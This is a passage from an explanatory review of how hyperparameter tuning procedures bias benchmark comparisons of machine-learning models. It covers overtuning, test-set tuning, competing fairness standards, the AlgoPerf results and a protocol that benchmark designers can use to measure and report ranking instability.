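Suppose the first configuration has a test error of 0.210. After 14 trials the search switches to one with a test error of 0.185, and after 90 trials it switches to one with a better validation score but a test error of 0.195. Overtuning is 0.195 − 0.185 = 0.010. The largest gain during the search was 0.210 − 0.185 = 0.025, so relative overtuning is 0.010 / 0.025 = 0.4, which means the search lost 40 per cent of that gain. If relative overtuning is above 1, the final choice has a higher test error than the first configuration tried.

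Schneider and colleagues calculated this for searches from seven published collections. They left out the 38.5 per cent of searches that had barely improved on the first configuration, because the ratio means little for them. About 60 per cent of the others showed no overtuning, and about 10 per cent ended with a choice worse than the first configuration. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15 per cent of searches ended with a worse configuration than they started with.

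Overtuning matters for a comparison because it affects some models more than others. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed random searches that Nagler and colleagues had run, with 500 trials each. The odds of any overtuning were about 5 times as high for CatBoost as for the elastic net, 3.8 times as high for XGBoost and 3.3 times as high for a neural network.

Test regret, the gap between the chosen configuration and the best one tried, also differed between models. Compared with the elastic net, it was higher by 0.012 for the neural network, 0.007 for CatBoost and 0.004 for XGBoost, averaged over three performance measures. If the neural network's best trial beat the elastic net's by 0.010, a difference of 0.012 in regret would put the elastic net ahead. Repeated cross-validation lowered regret by 0.007 compared with a single split, and using 5,000 examples instead of 500 lowered it by 0.010.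 Changing the engine had a smaller effect than either.

The models most prone to overtuning vary between collections. In two other collections, gradient boosting resisted overtuning well and neural networks were more prone to it. In a third, CatBoost was again among the worst, together with two neural networks.

One likely reason for the differences is how similar a model's configurations are. Say chance typically moves each validation score by σ, and ρ is the correlation between these chance movements for two configurations. The difference between their scores then has a typical error of

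σ × √(2(1 − ρ)).

This is about 0.45σ when ρ is 0.9 and σ when ρ is 0.5. If two configurations get nearly the same examples right, an easy validation set raises both scores equally and the comparison is fair. If they get different examples right, the validation set can favour one of them by chance. The variety that makes ensembling worthwhile therefore also makes it risky to pick a single configuration. RealMLP fits this account, since it gains most from ensembling and, according to Purucker and colleagues, was the most overtuned model in TabArena. CatBoost fits it less well, because it gained little from ensembling in TabArena but was heavily overtuned in the searches by Nagler and colleagues.

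Longer searches increase the risk, but not in proportion to their length. If 10 equally good configurations have scores with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the highest score will on average be 1.5σ above the true value. The gap grows to 2.5σ with 100 configurations, but only to 3.0σ with 500. In the statistical model that Schneider and colleagues fitted, the odds of overtuning rose until about three-quarters of the way through the 500 trials and then levelled off.

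The choice of search algorithm also has a small effect. HEBO and SMAC were slightly more likely than random search to overtune, but when they did, they lost about a quarter less of their gain. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the surrogate model may smooth out some of the noise and steer the search towards reliably good regions.

Ensembling can also overfit, because the greedy algorithm chooses by validation error in every round. With 200 configurations and 25 rounds, it compares 5,000 possible additions on the same validation examples. Averaging reduces the influence of any one lucky configuration, but the choice of members can still depend partly on luck. When Erickson and colleagues built ensembles from all the models in TabArena together, some neural networks got too much weight because they had overfitted the validation data.

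### What if everyone tuned on the test data?

The extreme case is to choose the configuration by its test score and then report that score. Textbooks forbid this, but some widely used programs for training image and language models do it. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 networks to measure the harm this does.

They used five benchmarks with eight networks each. For every network they ran 30 random searches of 30 trials, with a fresh split of the data each time. From each search they picked one configuration by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, then compared the test accuracy of the two. The table shows the results for three of the benchmarks: MNIST-1D, a simplified digit-recognition task; CIFAR-10, an image data set; and MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

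| Benchmark | Gain from choosing on test data (percentage points) | Typical variation between runs (percentage points) | Searches with no gain | Order of the eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% | Unchanged |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% | Unchanged |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% | One neighbouring pair swapped |

Choosing configurations on test data inflated every network's average score, but usually by less than the score varied from one run to the next. Often there was no inflation, nearly always because the same configuration was best on both sets of data. The top network on each of the five benchmarks stayed the same, and the only networks that swapped places had scores so close that their order meant little. In the shortfall formula, the error was measurable but nearly equal for all the networks, so it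 mostly cancelled.

Choosing a model's best trial on the test data inflates the model's score, and this advantage cancels out only if every model in the comparison gets it. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 86.2 to 86.0 per cent when the trials for both were chosen on validation data, and by 87.2 to 87.1 when they were chosen on test data. A researcher who used test data to choose only RoBERTa's trial would have reported a win for RoBERTa, by 87.1 to 86.2.

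Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to report test-set tuning openly, and their results suggest that it need not ruin a ranking. But the networks on each benchmark were fairly similar and had the same hyperparameters to tune, which probably helped to keep the inflation even. The inflation could be less even in a comparison of a neural network with an elastic net, because the two overtune so differently. Fregonara and colleagues point out that random search makes no use of earlier scores. A search method that learns from them could exploit the test data more thoroughly.

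## What would it mean to tune different models fairly?

People may call a comparison of two models fair by any of at least five standards, and making one thing equal between the models usually makes another unequal. Each standard suits a different question, so the same ranking can be right for one reader and misleading for another.

### Five standards of fairness

| Standard | What the researchers do | Question it answers |
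|---|---|---|
| Same engine and settings | Tune every model with one program, set up in one way | Which model does best with this tuning program? |
| Same number of trials | Try equally many configurations of each model | Which model does best after n attempts? |
| Same computing time | Give each model equally many hours on the same machine | Which model does best for a given amount of computation? |
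| Attainable best | Tune each model until it stops improving, by whatever method suits it | Which model can predict best? |
| Ordinary use | Run each model as a typical user would, often at its defaults | Which model does best for people who tune little or not at all? |

Using the same engine and settings for every model makes most sense for a company that tunes all its models with one program and plans to keep doing so. The result may not hold for anyone else. Kégl's plain Gaussian-process engine was the best of eleven for XGBoost and the worst for the SVM, so people who use another engine would learn little from comparing those two models with it.

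Giving each model the same number of trials works well when the models are closely related and their trials take about equally long. The count doesn't depend on the machine, so other researchers can repeat it exactly. But one trial can involve far more searching than another. *TabPack* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that trains 64 small neural networks side by side, each with randomly drawn hyperparameters, and combines up to 32 of them. A researcher counting training runs would record one trial, although the run tried 64 configurations. The count can also leave out earlier work. Akhtar and colleagues gave AdamW and Muon 23 configurations each, but they had added some of these after seeing earlier results.

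Giving each model equal computing time suits a user with a fixed budget, such as someone who rents a machine for a day, but the result then depends on how well the code is written. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the preparations for AlgoPerf, a competition between training algorithms. The organisers had written each task in two software frameworks, and the two versions differed in speed by up to 60 per cent until engineers reduced most of the gaps to 12 per cent or less.

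The best result a model can attain is the natural standard for judging what it is capable of, and TabArena's designers included ensembling with that standard in mind. It also suits a hospital that will use one model for years and can spend weeks tuning it, but it can mislead anyone with less time. Gorishniy and colleagues tested a version of TabPack in which all the networks share one carefully tuned set of hyperparameters. Its average rank was 1.4, against 1.6 for the ordinary version, a difference well within the reported variation. Tuning it on 17 data sets took 65.5 hours, while single runs of the ordinary version took 2.4 hours.

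Comparing models as people ordinarily use them is the right standard for the many people who train a model only once. It misleads when a poor default setting makes a good model perform badly, as Weka's did for the SVM with an RBF kernel. Ordinary users also differ, and an experienced analyst would have changed that default within minutes.

### Equal trials against equal time

Suppose two models each get six hours of tuning. The fast one takes one minute per trial and gets 360 trials, while the slow one takes thirty minutes and gets 12. With random search, the fast model's best trial will on average rank above 99.7 per cent of its configurations, and the slow model's best trial will rank above 92 per cent of its own.

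To see what this does to the scores, let both models have an effective number of hyperparameters of 2 and a spread w of 0.10. The formula for the median shortfall then gives about 0.0002 for the fast model and 0.0058 for the slow one. If the slow model's best possible score is 0.004 higher, these are the typical results:

| Rule | Fast model's trials | Slow model's trials | Typical winner | Lead |
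|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours each | 360 | 12 | Fast | 0.0016 |
| 12 trials each | 12 | 12 | Slow | 0.0040 |
| 360 trials each | 360 | 360 | Slow | 0.0040 |
| At most 100 trials and six hours | 100 | 12 | Fast | 0.0011 |

A fast model that takes one minute per trial finishes 12 trials in 12 minutes, while a slow model that takes 30 minutes per trial needs six hours. Comparing them at 12 trials each ignores the fast model's speed. If the slow model wins, a user with six hours would be badly advised to choose it on that basis, because the fast model could run 360 trials in that time. With 360 trials each, the slow model needs 180 hours. If it wins, a user who has that long should choose it, even if the fast model wins when each has six hours.

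None of these rules is a mistake, but a reader has to know which one the researchers used. Tabular benchmarks use different rules. TALENT allows 100 trials per model and specifies no time limit, while the AutoML Benchmark allows one or four hours and fixes no number of trials. TabZilla sets limits of 30 trials and ten hours. TabArena allows 200 configurations with up to an hour for each, so a slow model can use far more computation than a fast one.

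### How much tuning did each model get?

Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, limited both trials and time when they compared 23 models on 94 biomedical data sets. They tuned 21 of the models, nearly all by random search with up to 100 configurations plus the default. Each search could take up to six hours on a single split of the data, or up to two hours on small data sets, where they repeated the whole procedure on five splits. They state that these are equal allowances of time, "not equally exhaustive searches", and they publish the number of trials each model received.

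The median number of trials per data set was 100 for every model except iLTM, a pretrained model whose developers recommend a list of only 25 configurations. The number of trials differed between models on the data sets where tuning was slow. The table gives the lower quartile, meaning that a quarter of the data sets had this many trials or fewer.

| Model | Trials attempted | Trials that produced a score |
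|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, LightGBM, XGBoost, random forest | 100 | 100 |
| SVM | 87 | 86 |
| RealMLP | 62 | 47 |
| Elastic net | 34 | 33 |
| TabM | 24 | 22 |

TabM had less than a quarter as many tuning trials as the boosting models on many data sets. It still had the third-best average rank, and more trials might have moved it up. No two of the ten leading models differed significantly, so their order could change if tuning left some of them even slightly further from their best performance than others.

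However, fewer trials did not always mean a worse result. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues compared searches of up to 100 trials with searches of up to 25. The longer search found a better validation score but a worse test score in 26 per cent of the cases. TabM may therefore have been at less of a disadvantage than its trial counts suggest.

The hours were also not equal in every sense, because "the same computing time" has a definite meaning only for a particular machine. The boosting models, neural networks and pretrained models ran with a graphics processor, while the SVM, the random forest and the linear models ran on ordinary processors. A pretrained model called TabPFN-Wide rose from twelfth to ninth place on the classification tasks when the researchers used a larger graphics processor to repeat runs that had failed for lack of memory.

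### Two standards as competition rules

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* proposed AlgoPerf, a benchmark with separate tracks for two of the standards. Entrants submit training algorithms, and the organisers measure how long each takes to bring a network to a set validation score. The first competition had eight main workloads, each defined by a network, data set, target and time limit. They included image classification, speech recognition and translation.

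In the external-tuning track, the rules work like this:

1. The entrant supplies one search space, or a list of five configurations, for use on all the workloads.
2. For each workload, the organisers draw five configurations and train the network with each.
3. Only the fastest trial to reach the target counts.
4. The organisers repeat this with five random seeds and take the median time.

This is the standard of equal trials, and each entrant writes their own search space. The other four trials don't count against the entrant, so the track simulates a user who runs all five at once on five machines.

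The self-tuning track is close to ordinary use. The algorithm gets one run per seed and has to work without anyone tuning it for the workload. In the 2026 edition, an entrant supplies a single configuration for all nine workloads. The algorithm may adjust its own settings during training, but the time this takes counts. Entrants can still choose a different batch size for each workload to make full use of the machine's memory.

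### Did the same algorithms win both tracks?

The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams, and the two tracks had different winners. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, won the external-tuning track and was on average 28 per cent faster than the organisers' baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW, which does not use the usual schedule for lowering the learning rate, won the self-tuning track. It was 8 per cent faster than that track's baseline and the only entry to beat it.

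Kasimbeg and colleagues then scored the self-tuning winner as if it had entered the external track. It would have come eighth, behind the external baseline, which five entries had beaten. But on the seven workloads that both the self-tuning winner and the baseline trained successfully, the self-tuning winner was about 10 per cent faster.

A slow run on one altered workload may explain the low placing. AlgoPerf tested altered versions of some workloads as well as the originals, and counted a run as a failure if it took more than four times as long as the fastest entry. According to the published times, the self-tuning winner took roughly eight times as long as Distributed Shampoo on the altered version of an ad-click prediction task. Under the external rules, this would probably have cancelled its result on the original task as well.

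Distributed Shampoo was 24 per cent faster than Schedule-Free AdamW, the self-tuning winner, on the seven workloads that both trained, but it had five trials. If each trial runs on its own machine until the fastest one finishes, the five together use 5 × 0.76 = 3.8 times as much machine time as the single self-tuning run. Distributed Shampoo is the better choice for someone who has spare machines and wants a trained network soon, and Schedule-Free AdamW is better for someone who pays by the machine-hour.

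In September 2026, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues) reported new results for the self-tuning track, covering 13 entries and nine workloads. An improved version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first, although it reached the target on only six of the nine workloads.

The update also includes an experiment that compares the two standards directly. The researchers trained networks with 100 configurations of each of four optimizers on every workload. They divided each workload's time limit by the time a configuration needed to reach the target, so a score of 2 means half the allowed time. For runs that fell short, they projected the time from the progress so far, up to twice the limit. They then averaged the scores over the workloads in two ways:

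| Optimizer | Best single configuration for all workloads | Best configuration for each workload | Share kept with a single configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW (a relative of AdamW) | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| DiLoCo (AdamW with a second, slower round of updates) | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

In the same training runs, NAdamW performs best if one configuration must be used for every workload, while Muon is clearly best if each workload gets its own. If the search tries at most five configurations, DiLoCo has the highest expected score, because only one of its 100 configurations did very badly, compared with about 70 each for Muon and NAdamW.

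The scores for separately tuned workloads are probably a little too high, because the researchers reported the best of 100 results. Luck would have to have raised Muon's score much more than the others' to explain its lead of 0.46.

A single configuration's result can also depend more on its settings than on the algorithm. The entry in second place was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past corrections to AdamW. Its settings introduced this average gradually over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000, so the average never had much effect and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth. AdEMAMix did best on the larger language models in the study by Semenov and colleagues, who tuned it for that task.

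### Pretrained models without tuning

In tabular comparisons, researchers leave pretrained models untuned more often than other models. These pretrained models predict from the user's examples without adjusting their weights. Gorishniy and colleagues ran two of them, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, at their defaults but fully tuned most of the rivals. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LakeMLB*, did the same and tuned the conventional neural networks by grid search.

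Leaving a pretrained model untuned may look like a handicap, but it often costs little. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues tuned settings such as how the model prepares the data, and compared the test results with those at the defaults:

| Model | Data sets where tuning helped | Data sets where the default was better |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 (pretrained) | 42.5% | 46.2% |
| RealTabPFNv2.5 (pretrained) | 46.9% | 39.5% |
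| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 68.8% | 23.7% |
| LightGBM | 74.5% | 22.3% |
| XGBoost | 84.0% | 14.9% |
| SVM | 93.5% | 5.4% |

The remaining data sets were ties. Tuning TabPFNv2.5 helped no more often than it hurt. TabICLv2 gained from tuning almost as often as LightGBM did, so a study that tunes only LightGBM may well put TabICLv2 at a disadvantage. These counts don't measure the size of the gains, so the average loss from skipping tuning could still be small.

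Even the default is not always well defined, because developers publish several versions of a pretrained model. On one of Pan and colleagues' tasks, sorting books into 40 categories, TabPFNv3 got 4 per cent right and XGBoost 32 per cent. A commercial version of TabPFNv3 that can read columns of text got 54 per cent. Choosing the version mattered more on this task than any ordinary tuning could. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues treat the choice of version as a hyperparameter. On classification tasks, their search for RealTabPFNv2.5 picks from nine pretrained networks.

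Time is also hard to compare. Gorishniy and colleagues compared the tuning time of conventional models with the prediction time of pretrained ones, because those are the stages where each does most of its computation. In TabBioMed, the median prediction time for 1,000 rows was 76 seconds for RealTabPFNv2.5 and 0.02 seconds for LightGBM. At those speeds, if tuning LightGBM takes six hours, RealTabPFNv2.5 takes less time overall only up to roughly 280,000 predictions. The pretrained model would therefore take less time for a study of a few hundred patients, but much more for a service that scores millions of transactions.

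### Do the developers' earlier choices count as tuning?

Before releasing a pretrained model, its developers test many alternatives as they choose its architecture, training tables and default settings. This is arguably tuning on a large scale, done once for all users. If so, an "untuned" pretrained model has had far more tuning than a gradient-boosting model with 100 trials, and comparing the two by computing time leaves out most of that tuning.

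Developers' work on a model's defaults arguably shouldn't count as tuning in a comparison, because tuning there means fitting the settings to the data set at hand, and the defaults were chosen years earlier without it. Users don't have to repeat that work, and nobody counts the years that developers spent on XGBoost either. This seems right for someone deciding which model to run. But the earlier work does matter to a researcher who wants to know whether pretraining is a better idea than boosting, because a rival with equally refined defaults might have done just as well.

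The counterargument fails if the model has already seen the test data. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues checked for this and found that 15 of their 94 tasks shared source data with the training tables of at least one pretrained model. Eleven of the overlaps involved iLTM, which some of the same researchers had developed. When they removed all 15 tasks, four of the five leading models stayed in the top five by average rank, and iLTM rose from seventh to sixth. Overlap therefore doesn't seem to explain the success of the pretrained models. The check covers only training data, though. Developers may also have used public data sets to choose between designs, which is harder to trace.

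### Is the search space part of the method?

Kasimbeg and colleagues argue in their 2025 analysis, as *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* did earlier, that a training algorithm is incomplete until it comes with defaults or a search space. Nobody can run an algorithm without choosing its learning rate, so whoever chooses it completes the design. They want inventors to specify these settings themselves and to publish a tuning procedure that adapts to the user's budget. Gorishniy and colleagues take a similar view of TabPack. They count the ranges from which it draws its 64 networks among its own hyperparameters, and they never tune those ranges for a particular data set.

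On this view, it is fair for models to have search spaces of different quality. If Muon's developers offer better search ranges than a rival's, Muon is the better product, and its users benefit. Inventors also can't take credit, under this view, for results that depend on private know-how.

One objection to letting teams choose their own search spaces is that it rewards those with money and staff. Scoring one entry in the first external-tuning track took about 3,500 hours on average on a machine with eight graphics processors. The organisers paid for that, but a team that wanted to test ten versions of its search space beforehand under the same rules would have had to supply about 35,000 hours itself. A small university group could invent a better algorithm and still lose because it could not afford the computing needed to find good ranges.

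The two entries in the 2026 update that used the Muon algorithm show how much such work can raise a score. With the same code, switching from one entry's hyperparameters to the other's raised the score from 0.314 to 0.423. With the better hyperparameters, dividing the matrix calculations among the graphics processors raised it from 0.383 to 0.423.

More tuning does not guarantee a good result, however. The AdEMAMix entry that came twelfth took its settings from the experiment with 100 configurations on each workload, but still finished far behind the accidental AdamW. Once a team publishes good settings, anyone can use them, including small groups that need a strong baseline.

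Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing an optimizer to use now should prefer the one with good settings, however much tuning it took to find them, but someone deciding which new idea deserves more research needs to know how much of the lead came from the idea. If reviewers use the first kind of ranking to judge new ideas, they may reject a promising algorithm before anyone has tuned it properly, much as rotation forest went largely unused while its default was 10 trees.

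## What can benchmark designers do to limit and report the bias?

Benchmark designers can measure and report how much their ranking depends on the tuning procedure, though they can't remove the bias completely because they have to tune the models somehow. A practical protocol is to fix the procedure before seeing any results, rerun the comparison with a different kind of tuning method, repeat every search with new random seeds, count how often the winning model changes, and limit claims to the procedures tested.

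### Fix the procedure before seeing results

Before the first trial, designers can write down the models, data sets, engines, search spaces, budgets, selection rule and performance measure, as well as how they will treat failed trials and how large a lead counts as a win. This stops them from trying several procedures and publishing the one that ranks their favourite model first.

*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalyses a published benchmark and shows how much its ranking varies with these choices. The choice of data sets alone can change which algorithm comes first. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tuned ten algorithms that learn behaviour, such as controlling a robot, from recorded data. When they drew 10 of their 57 continuous-control data sets at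 random, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first about 25 per cent of the time. They also searched through such subsets and found, for each of three algorithms, some that ranked it first.

Plans often have to change, so designers should keep a dated log of the changes. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) kept a log for *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, which studies the effect of scoring choices on rankings rather than the effect of tuning. They froze their plan in October 2026 and logged 147 amendments. They also disclose that they chose the margin for one of their main comparisons after the freeze, so readers can give that result less weight.

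Fixing the procedure prevents selective choices, but it does nothing about an engine that happens to suit some models better than others.

### Rerun with a different kind of engine

The second engine should search differently from the first. Random search and an engine that learns from finished trials make a good pair, and the random trials also provide a tuning curve. Two engines of the same kind may share weaknesses. In Kégl's experiment, AX and BayesOpt, which both used Gaussian processes, did well on the random forests and had their lowest scores on the neural network. A designer who used only these two might have wrongly concluded from their agreement that the engine hardly mattered.

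When benchmark designers rerun a comparison with a different tuning method, they should keep the search spaces, budgets and data splits the same. Otherwise, it is unclear what caused a change in the ranking. *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints* (2025), a paper on generating artificial patients for clinical trials, includes reruns of this kind, with other search methods and other search seeds.

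Benchmark designers can find rankings that depend on one tuning engine by repeating the comparison with a second, but this won't expose a weakness that both engines share or a search space that is too narrow.

### Repeat whole searches with new seeds

Two engines may also produce different winners by chance, so each search needs repeats. Bouthillier and colleagues compared two methods. A full repeat runs the whole search again with new random choices. The faster method searches once and then retrains the winning configuration many times. With 200 trials per search, 100 full repeats take about 20,000 trainings, while one search and 100 retrainings take about 300. In their experiments, full repeats took 1,070 hours and the faster method took 21.

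The retrained scores are correlated because they all come from the same search, so averaging them removes less noise than averaging independent scores would. If the correlation between two scores is 0.2, 100 retrainings are about as precise as five full repeats. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the starting weights between retrainings, which is the usual practice, 100 retrainings were at most about as precise as two full repeats. When they also changed the data split and everything else except the search, 100 retrainings were as precise as 2 to 100 full repeats, depending on the task.

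Retraining is still a useful check on a lucky score. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026), a study of drug molecules that make cells destroy particular proteins, reports a search that used a single seed. The best configuration had an AUC of 0.764 in the search but only 0.603 when retrained over five seeds. However, retraining can't show which configuration another search would have chosen, and the protocol requires that information.

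Each repeat should use a new data split, shared by all models and both engines. Eve and colleagues found that averaging over 20 splits could make a performance estimate as precise as one from a test set as much as 11 times the size. Repeats reduce the effect of chance, but if an engine consistently favours one model, repeating the comparison only makes the wrong result look more certain.

### Separate the engine's effect from search noise

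If designers repeat each search, they can check whether one model's lead over another changes between two tuning engines by more than chance would produce. This change is called the interaction between model and engine. If each score is the average of r independent searches, and the scores of single searches have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the change is 2σ/√r.

In the earlier example with three engines, A's lead was 0.007 smaller with engine 2 than with engine 1. If σ is 0.003, running one search for each model with each engine gives this change a standard error of 0.006, so it could easily be due to chance. Running five searches for each reduces the standard error to 0.0027, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

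For many models and data sets, a linear mixed-effects model can do all these calculations together. It splits each score y into

y = μ + M + E + ME + D + DM + DE + DME + ε.

Here μ is the overall average, and M, E and D are the effects of the model, engine and data set. ME is the advantage an engine gives a model on average, DME is the extra advantage on one data set, and ε is search noise. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it treats the data sets as a sample from a larger population, and the models and engines as the specific ones under study.

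Both ME and DME can cause inversions. An engine that helps A on half of the data sets and B on the other half has no average effect, so ME is zero, but DME may be large. With only one search per combination, designers cannot separate DME from ε. Repeating each search solves this, because any difference between two searches with the same model, engine and data set must be noise.

*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) explains how to test such terms. The researcher fits the statistical model with and without the term and compares how probable the observed scores are under each version. For ten models and two engines, ME has nine free values, so twice the gain in log-likelihood would have to exceed about 16.9 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Hagmann and colleagues use interactions to test whether one language system's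 advantage depends on a property of the text, such as its readability. A benchmark designer can replace that property with the engine.

A statistically significant interaction may still be too small to matter. In one of Hagmann and colleagues' examples, a method for summarising text scored 44.72 and its baseline 44.15. The difference was highly significant, but the effect size was only 0.1. Designers should therefore report the size of the interaction in the units of the score.

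They can also calculate what share of the variation comes from real differences between models:

reliability = var(M) / [ var(M) + var(ME) + var(ε) ].

If the typical sizes of M, ME and ε are 0.010, 0.004 and 0.003, reliability is 80 per cent. This calculation adapts a formula that Hagmann and colleagues apply to test sentences, and they cite a scale on which 75 to 90 per cent is good. Weak models at the bottom of a ranking increase var(M), so reliability can be high even when the order of the top two models is in doubt.

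*LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (Geburek, Mallik and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of analysis to tuning experiments with three engines, more than 30 tasks and 50 seeds. It first checked whether the seed explained any engine's results, whether any task failed to separate the engines, and whether the differences between engines depended on the budget. In that data they did, so a benchmark with several budgets should include the budget in the analysis. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) follows the same approach. Both papers compare engines, so a benchmark designer has to add the models being compared to the analysis.

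Two other papers deal with repeated runs that are not independent. *DECoVaC* (2019) describes an analysis with separate terms for random seeds and configurations. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) reports 50 evaluation runs per experiment and includes a term for the search each run came from. Without such a term, ten retrainings of one winning configuration would wrongly count as ten independent searches.

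Geburek and colleagues warn that the formulas are easy to misuse because they are easy to change, and that a complicated formula may show differences that don't exist. They recommend using simple formulas, testing every added term and reporting fully.

### Count the winner inversions

The inversion rate, which is how often the winner of a pair of models changes with the tuning engine, is easier to understand than an interaction term, but it needs a baseline. For each pair of models on each data set, designers can check whether the same model wins under two different engines. Repeating the check with the same engine and two different seeds gives the rate due to chance alone, which is missing from Kégl's study.

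Suppose A beats B in four of five searches with engine 1 and in one of five with engine 2. The winners differ in 17 of the 25 pairs made up of one search from each engine (68 per cent), and in 4 of the 10 pairs within each engine (40 per cent). The excess of 28 percentage points is the estimated effect of the engine. If A's true chances of winning with engines 1 and 2 are p₁ and p₂, the expected excess is (p₁ − p₂)². The estimate from a single contest is very uncertain and may be negative, so the designers should average it over all contests.

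Benchmark designers should also show where the inversions occur. Lu and colleagues found 13 reversals in 57 checks of scoring choices, but ten of the 13 involved the choice between a fixed threshold and one fitted to each model. Similarly, a single engine with unsuitable defaults could cause most of the inversions in a tuning study. Reporting the inversion rate separately for the top few models is also useful. Counting inversions measures the problem but does not correct any model's score.

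### Limit the claim to the procedures tested

If A wins with both engines, the designers can say that A beat B with these two engines, search spaces and budgets. If the winner depends on the engine, they should report both results without ranking A and B.

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest a stricter rule than comparing averages. They accept model A as better only if its win rate over paired runs is clearly above one half and could plausibly be 75 per cent or more. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30 per cent of real improvements and reported a false one about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent and 10 per cent when comparing single runs. Benchmark designers should apply the rule to each tuning engine separately, because an engine that favours A will also raise A's win rate.

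A benchmark that declares ties cautiously may hide real differences between models. Lu and colleagues call two systems tied when different scoring choices produce different winners. On two sets of translation results, this rule caught all 14 reversals, but 66 per cent of the declared ties in one set and 88 per cent in the other were false. Limiting a claim to the engine and budget tested also leaves readers who use another engine or a larger budget without an answer.

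### What the protocol costs

A benchmark with 10 models, 50 data sets, 2 engines, 5 seeds and 100 trials per search needs

10 × 50 × 2 × 5 × 100 = 500,000 trainings.

About 500,000 training runs at one minute each would take almost a year on one machine, or three and a half days on 100 machines. At one hour each, they would take 57 years of machine time. Omi and colleagues used nearly a million GPU-hours to train about 163,000 models, or roughly six GPU-hours each.

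The designers could instead train 1,000 configurations of each model on each data set and store the results. That also takes

10 × 50 × 1,000 = 500,000 trainings,

but any number of engines can then search the stored table, with as many seeds as the designers like. A third engine would add 250,000 trainings to the direct method and none to the table. Kégl's 875 configurations, five data sets and ten splits required about 44,000 trainings. Running 25 searches per engine directly, at his largest budget and with all ten splits for every trial, would have taken about 2.6 million.

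Tuning engines that search a stored table of results can choose only the configurations in it. With many hyperparameters, these configurations lie far apart, so an engine that works by small steps loses its advantage. If the table holds only one score per configuration, it also leaves out the variation between training runs, so the measured search noise will be too low.

The table is most useful if it includes the validation and test scores, training time and any failure for every split. Others can use the training times to set budgets in hours, and stored predictions to test post-hoc ensembling. Omi and colleagues released all their trained models with scores and hyperparameters. However, they used random search and TPE, and TPE concentrates its trials where earlier results were good, so a tuning method that searches elsewhere would find fewer stored configurations.

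Designers without enough compute for either option could use the second engine only for the three leading models. This adds 75,000 trainings to the first engine's 250,000, for a total of 325,000. A rule from Lu and colleagues can help them choose which models to include. The winner can't change if its lead is larger than the two models' score changes added together. If switching engines changes each score by at most 0.005, only models within 0.010 of the leader could overtake it. The shortcut fails if the first engine tuned a good model so badly that it scored too low to be included.

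### What the reporting checklists ask for

Researchers who follow the *Show Your Work* checklist for language-processing research report their computing equipment, average running time, data splits, validation scores and code. If they tune their models, they also report the range of each hyperparameter, the best configurations, the number of trials, the search method, the selection criterion and a tuning curve.

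*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers a 32-item checklist for scientists who use machine learning to support claims in their own fields. It covers how they selected and tuned their models, whether their baselines are appropriate, how uncertain their results are, and where they don't expect those results to hold. The checklist wasn't written for research on machine-learning methods, though Kapoor and colleagues say that parts of it could be useful there.

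Neither checklist covers everything that a reader needs to judge this bias:

| Detail | *Show Your Work* | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Yes | Within a general item on tuning |
| Engine version | Only through the code | Yes, with other software versions |
| Engine settings | Only through the code | Within the general item |
| Search ranges | Yes | Within the general item |
| Completed and failed trials per model | Only the total number of trials | Not by name |
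| Best values at the edge of a range | Readers can work it out | Not by name |
| Results with a second engine | No | No |

An engine's version matters because developers may change its defaults between releases. Failed trials matter because they can leave one model with far fewer useful trials than its rivals. TabBioMed's published counts are an example of how to report them. Omi and colleagues also give the number of trained models per algorithm. Most algorithms had 200 per continuous-control data set, but VQ-BeT, a method that imitates demonstrations, averaged 155. Readers can't tell from the totals alone whether the missing runs crashed or never started.

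Good values at the edge of a range suggest that better ones lie outside it. To check for this, Omi and colleagues counted trials with at least one hyperparameter within 5 per cent of either end of its range. Many trials meet this criterion by chance. With ten hyperparameters drawn uniformly from their ranges, 65 per cent of random trials would. Omi and colleagues therefore compared the share of such trials in the best tenth with the share in all trials. The two were almost equal for most algorithms, but for CQL the share was 83.3 per cent in the best tenth and 78.5 per cent overall. CQL also came last in continuous control, so its ranges are worth checking. A separate count for each hyperparameter would be better, because the combined share can hide a single range that is too narrow.

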